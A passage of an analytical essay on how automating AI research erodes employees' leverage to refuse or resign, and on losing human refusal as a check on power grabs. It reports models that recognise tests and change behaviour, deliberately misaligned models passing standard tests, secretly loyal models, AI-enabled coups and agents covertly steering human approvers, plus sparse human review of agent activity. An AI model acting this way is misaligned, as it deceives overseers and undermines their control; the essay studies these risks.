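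Suppose the person who makes those decisions leaves, and a less experienced successor needs 20 days to make them. Before automation, the project would have taken 110 days instead of 100, a delay of 10 percent. After automation, it takes 20 days instead of 10, so losing the same person halves the company's speed.

Something like this has begun to happen. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing far more code. According to another Anthropic study, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. In the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed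 successfully needed at least one human intervention.

So far, companies have gained much less than a tenfold speed-up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI assistance explained most of the increase. By the formula, a company would get a 1.9-fold speed-up if AI did about 47 percent of the work instantly. The comparison is rough, because progress on benchmarks isn't the same as the speed of research, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most useful. Still, the slow parts clearly matter a great deal at a company where AI writes nine-tenths of the code.

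Some of those slow parts don't depend on people. If a project is waiting for chips, a researcher who takes longer to decide may not delay it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. If the relationship also held in reverse, losing a share of their labour would slow progress by a smaller share, and their threat to leave would be weaker than the ten-day project suggests.

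A company also has a strong reason to automate any step where people are the bottleneck. Raising the automated share from 90 to 95 percent would double the maximum speed-up, from ten times to 20 times. As AI does more of the work, leaving a step to people puts the company at a greater disadvantage, especially if a rival might automate it first. A professor quoted in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means." Employees' extra leverage would then last only until AI could do their step too.

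### Who would keep their leverage

A few senior people will probably do the last 10 percent of the work. At Anthropic, new employees usually carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced employees design their own approach to a goal they are given, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. AI has been taking over this work in roughly the same order, so junior researchers and ordinary engineers are likely to lose leverage first.

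Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the biggest decisions, such as whether to release a model. They are therefore among the hardest people to automate, but they are also the people staff are trying to pressure, so the difficulty of replacing them gives staff little leverage.

For senior researchers outside management, the effect depends on whether their value rises faster than their number falls. Suppose automation cuts their number from 100 to ten but raises the cost of replacing each one from $20 million to $100 million. Each person who joins the threat over the $500 million contract then adds $50 million to the company's expected cost of refusing, so nine of the ten must join. Ten colleagues can find out what they all think much more easily than 100 can. But the threat is too weak if two stay out, and people this senior are likely to own a lot of shares,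 which may make them reluctant to join.

Companies might also create a shortage of senior researchers. If they stop hiring junior researchers because agents do the junior work, fewer people will gain the experience needed to succeed the senior staff. The senior staff who remain would then have more leverage, unless AI learns to exercise judgement first.

Anthropic tested AI models' research judgement on 129 real cases in which a researcher had taken a project in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It judged the model's answer better 51 percent of the time for the best model in November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for a newer model by April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen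 well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

Evidence from OpenAI is also mixed. According to The Rundown AI, the company's researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said its Codex agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Such insights are part of the "recipe" that makes a researcher damaging to lose. Researchers complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop", yet one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

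Agents may also make tacit knowledge less exclusive to individual researchers. If agents ran a team's failed experiments and kept complete records, a departing researcher's successor could ask another agent to search those records. The successor might still not know which ones to trust, but would repeat fewer expensive mistakes.

### Safety researchers

Some people who work on AI safety think its researchers have little time left to use their leverage. According to an argument that circulated online in early 2026, their skills might be scarce for only another 12 to 18 months. If AI could do 40 percent of a junior safety researcher's work and that share kept rising quickly, threatening to leave would soon give researchers little leverage. The 40 percent figure was hypothetical, and nobody has good data on how fast the share is rising.

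One critic replied that safety researchers had never had leverage of their own. In this critic's view, companies pay for safety research largely to keep the star researchers who build their models, many of whom care about safety, so safety staff would lose their protection only when AI replaced the stars. Another critic strongly disagreed that safety researchers lacked leverage. A third doubted that human safety research would still matter by the time AI could do such a complex job by itself.

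The earlier figures partly support the first critic. If replacing a safety researcher costs $2 million, stopping the $500 million contract requires more than 400 of them to threaten to leave. If AI cuts that cost to $500,000, the number rises to more than 1,600. No company is likely to have even 400 safety researchers ready to resign, so the threat of resignation gives them little leverage for automation to take away. They would still have other sources of leverage, such as publicity and the support of model builders.

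AI can already do some safety research very well. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team had also studied. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

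Checking whether an AI system is trustworthy is harder to hand over to AI. Pistillo and colleagues point out that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard tests have also failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. If one model certifies another, both may have the same fault. Customers, courts and regulators may therefore want a person to vouch for the result, which would give safety researchers leverage that doesn't depend on working faster than AI.

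However, a company might need very few people for this. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff review about 50 of them. A small team that managers chose for its loyalty could handle that many. A legal requirement for human review would protect objectors only if it also guaranteed the reviewers independence and enough time to do the job.

### Losing the power to refuse

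Automation could also remove a restraint on people who want to do something terrible. Large projects have usually needed many willing participants, and if enough of them refuse, the project stops. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research institute Forethought, argues that a small group could seize power by using advanced AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused. The group might be the leaders of a government or of an AI company.

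One danger Forethought described is a model with a secret loyalty to one person. Today an executive who wanted such a model would need help from the people who prepare its training data, run the training and test the result. Suppose the project needs 50 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 8 percent. If AI agents do most of the work and the project needs only three people, that chance rises to about 86 percent. It would probably be higher still, because an executive can vet three people for loyalty more carefully than 50.

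Employees also can't refuse work they don't know about, and a whistleblower law is of little help if nobody inside the company has seen the violation. According to Pistillo and colleagues, less than 0.01 percent of agent activity at Anthropic and OpenAI reaches dedicated human safety review. Outsiders may not see the most capable systems either. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of their best research models for internal use.

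Developers can train AI to refuse as well. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. A model that refused reliably would be a strong safeguard, because millions of copies could refuse the same order. But the people who control its training could train it to stop refusing. Copies of one model are also much less independent than 50 employees, so if one copy accepts a false justification, the others may too.

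Human refusal has never been a complete safeguard. Many people have willingly taken part in atrocities, and others have obeyed out of fear. Even if AI agents did all of a company's research, the company would still need people to supply chips, electricity and buildings. Those people could stop a project by refusing to help, though they would know much less than today's researchers about what the chips were doing.

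### What researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They often worried about the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming and gradually becomes able to do research by itself. They disagreed about how soon this would happen, and academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth.

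The interviews took place before most of the gains that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, and the sample isn't representative. The interviewers invited 182 people, many because they had published work on the subject or thought about it, and only 25 agreed to take part. Company researchers may know more about the latest systems than academics do, but they have more reason to believe in their employer's plans.

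OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had achieved its goal of building an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pistillo and colleagues cite this plan as evidence that companies expect to complete the handoff of research to AI in 2027 or 2028. They count the handoff as complete only when people no longer direct, review or authorise any of the work, whereas OpenAI describes a researcher that works under human supervision. Meeting OpenAI's target would therefore still leave some people in the process, but the company could need far fewer of them.

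Expectations about AI can change leverage before the technology does. A manager who thinks researchers will be easy to replace in 18 months has a reason to answer a petition with a long review. Researchers who expect the same may speak up sooner, or avoid disputes and earn as much as they can while companies still pay a premium for them.

### Turning temporary power into lasting rules

A threat to resign can stop working long before AI can do the whole job. Suppose 60 researchers would join a threat to resign over the $500 million contract, and the cost of replacing each one falls steadily from $20 million to $5 million over two years. Their threat is more than strong enough at the start, but it becomes too weak after about 11 months, when the replacement cost has fallen to about $13.3 million each.

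Winning a promise during those 11 months isn't enough if the company can break it in the twelfth. Economists call this a commitment problem. Google agreed to an ethics board when it needed DeepMind's founders to sell, and the board met once. Lovely calls promises with nothing to back them up "marketing". Anthropic's recent training delay was also voluntary, and the company could drop similar plans at any time. A lasting rule needs an enforcer whose power doesn't depend on researchers being scarce, such as a court, a regulator or an independent auditor.

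Staff could ask their employers to support such laws, or to make specific promises in the safety frameworks that California requires large developers to follow. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies list the decisions they will never leave to AI, which might include approving a large training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't specified which ones. Staff could demand that list, a request that is easy to understand, and everyone would know whether the company had published it.

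A human signature is a weak safeguard if people approve whatever AI recommends. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, participants whose AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour one option chose that option 86 percent of the time. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant flawed proposals among the real ones and measure how often people reject them. Governments could require companies to disclose the results, along with how autonomously AI works on each kind of research task.

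Researchers may find it easier to unite behind disclosure than behind strict limits. Almost everyone Field and colleagues interviewed favoured measures to increase transparency, but they disagreed about "red lines" that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. Disclosure could give legislators and the public the information they need to act after employees have lost their leverage, though it wouldn't stop a company by itself.

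Locking in rules now is risky because nobody knows which human decisions will matter most in 2028, and a badly written rule could outlast the people who understood its purpose. Requiring an annual review would reduce this risk but give companies regular chances to weaken the rule. Employees also have no special right to decide how society should govern AI after their skills stop being scarce. They would have a better claim if they used their leverage to get companies to accept laws that elected legislatures could later change.

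A campaign could also encourage executives to automate faster, because automation would leave fewer employees who could sign petitions. This effect may be small, since competition already gives companies a strong reason to automate. If the bottleneck argument is right, a few senior researchers might do better to wait until they are even harder to replace, but waiting would be a large risk for most of their colleagues.

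Lovely doubts that employees can turn their companies away from automating AI research, the companies' top goal, but thinks employees have a lot of influence over military contracts. Their influence over limits on how companies use automated researchers probably falls somewhere in between. A company that expects to earn trillions of dollars from automation won't give it up if 60 people threaten to leave, but it might agree to let an outside auditor check who approves each training run.
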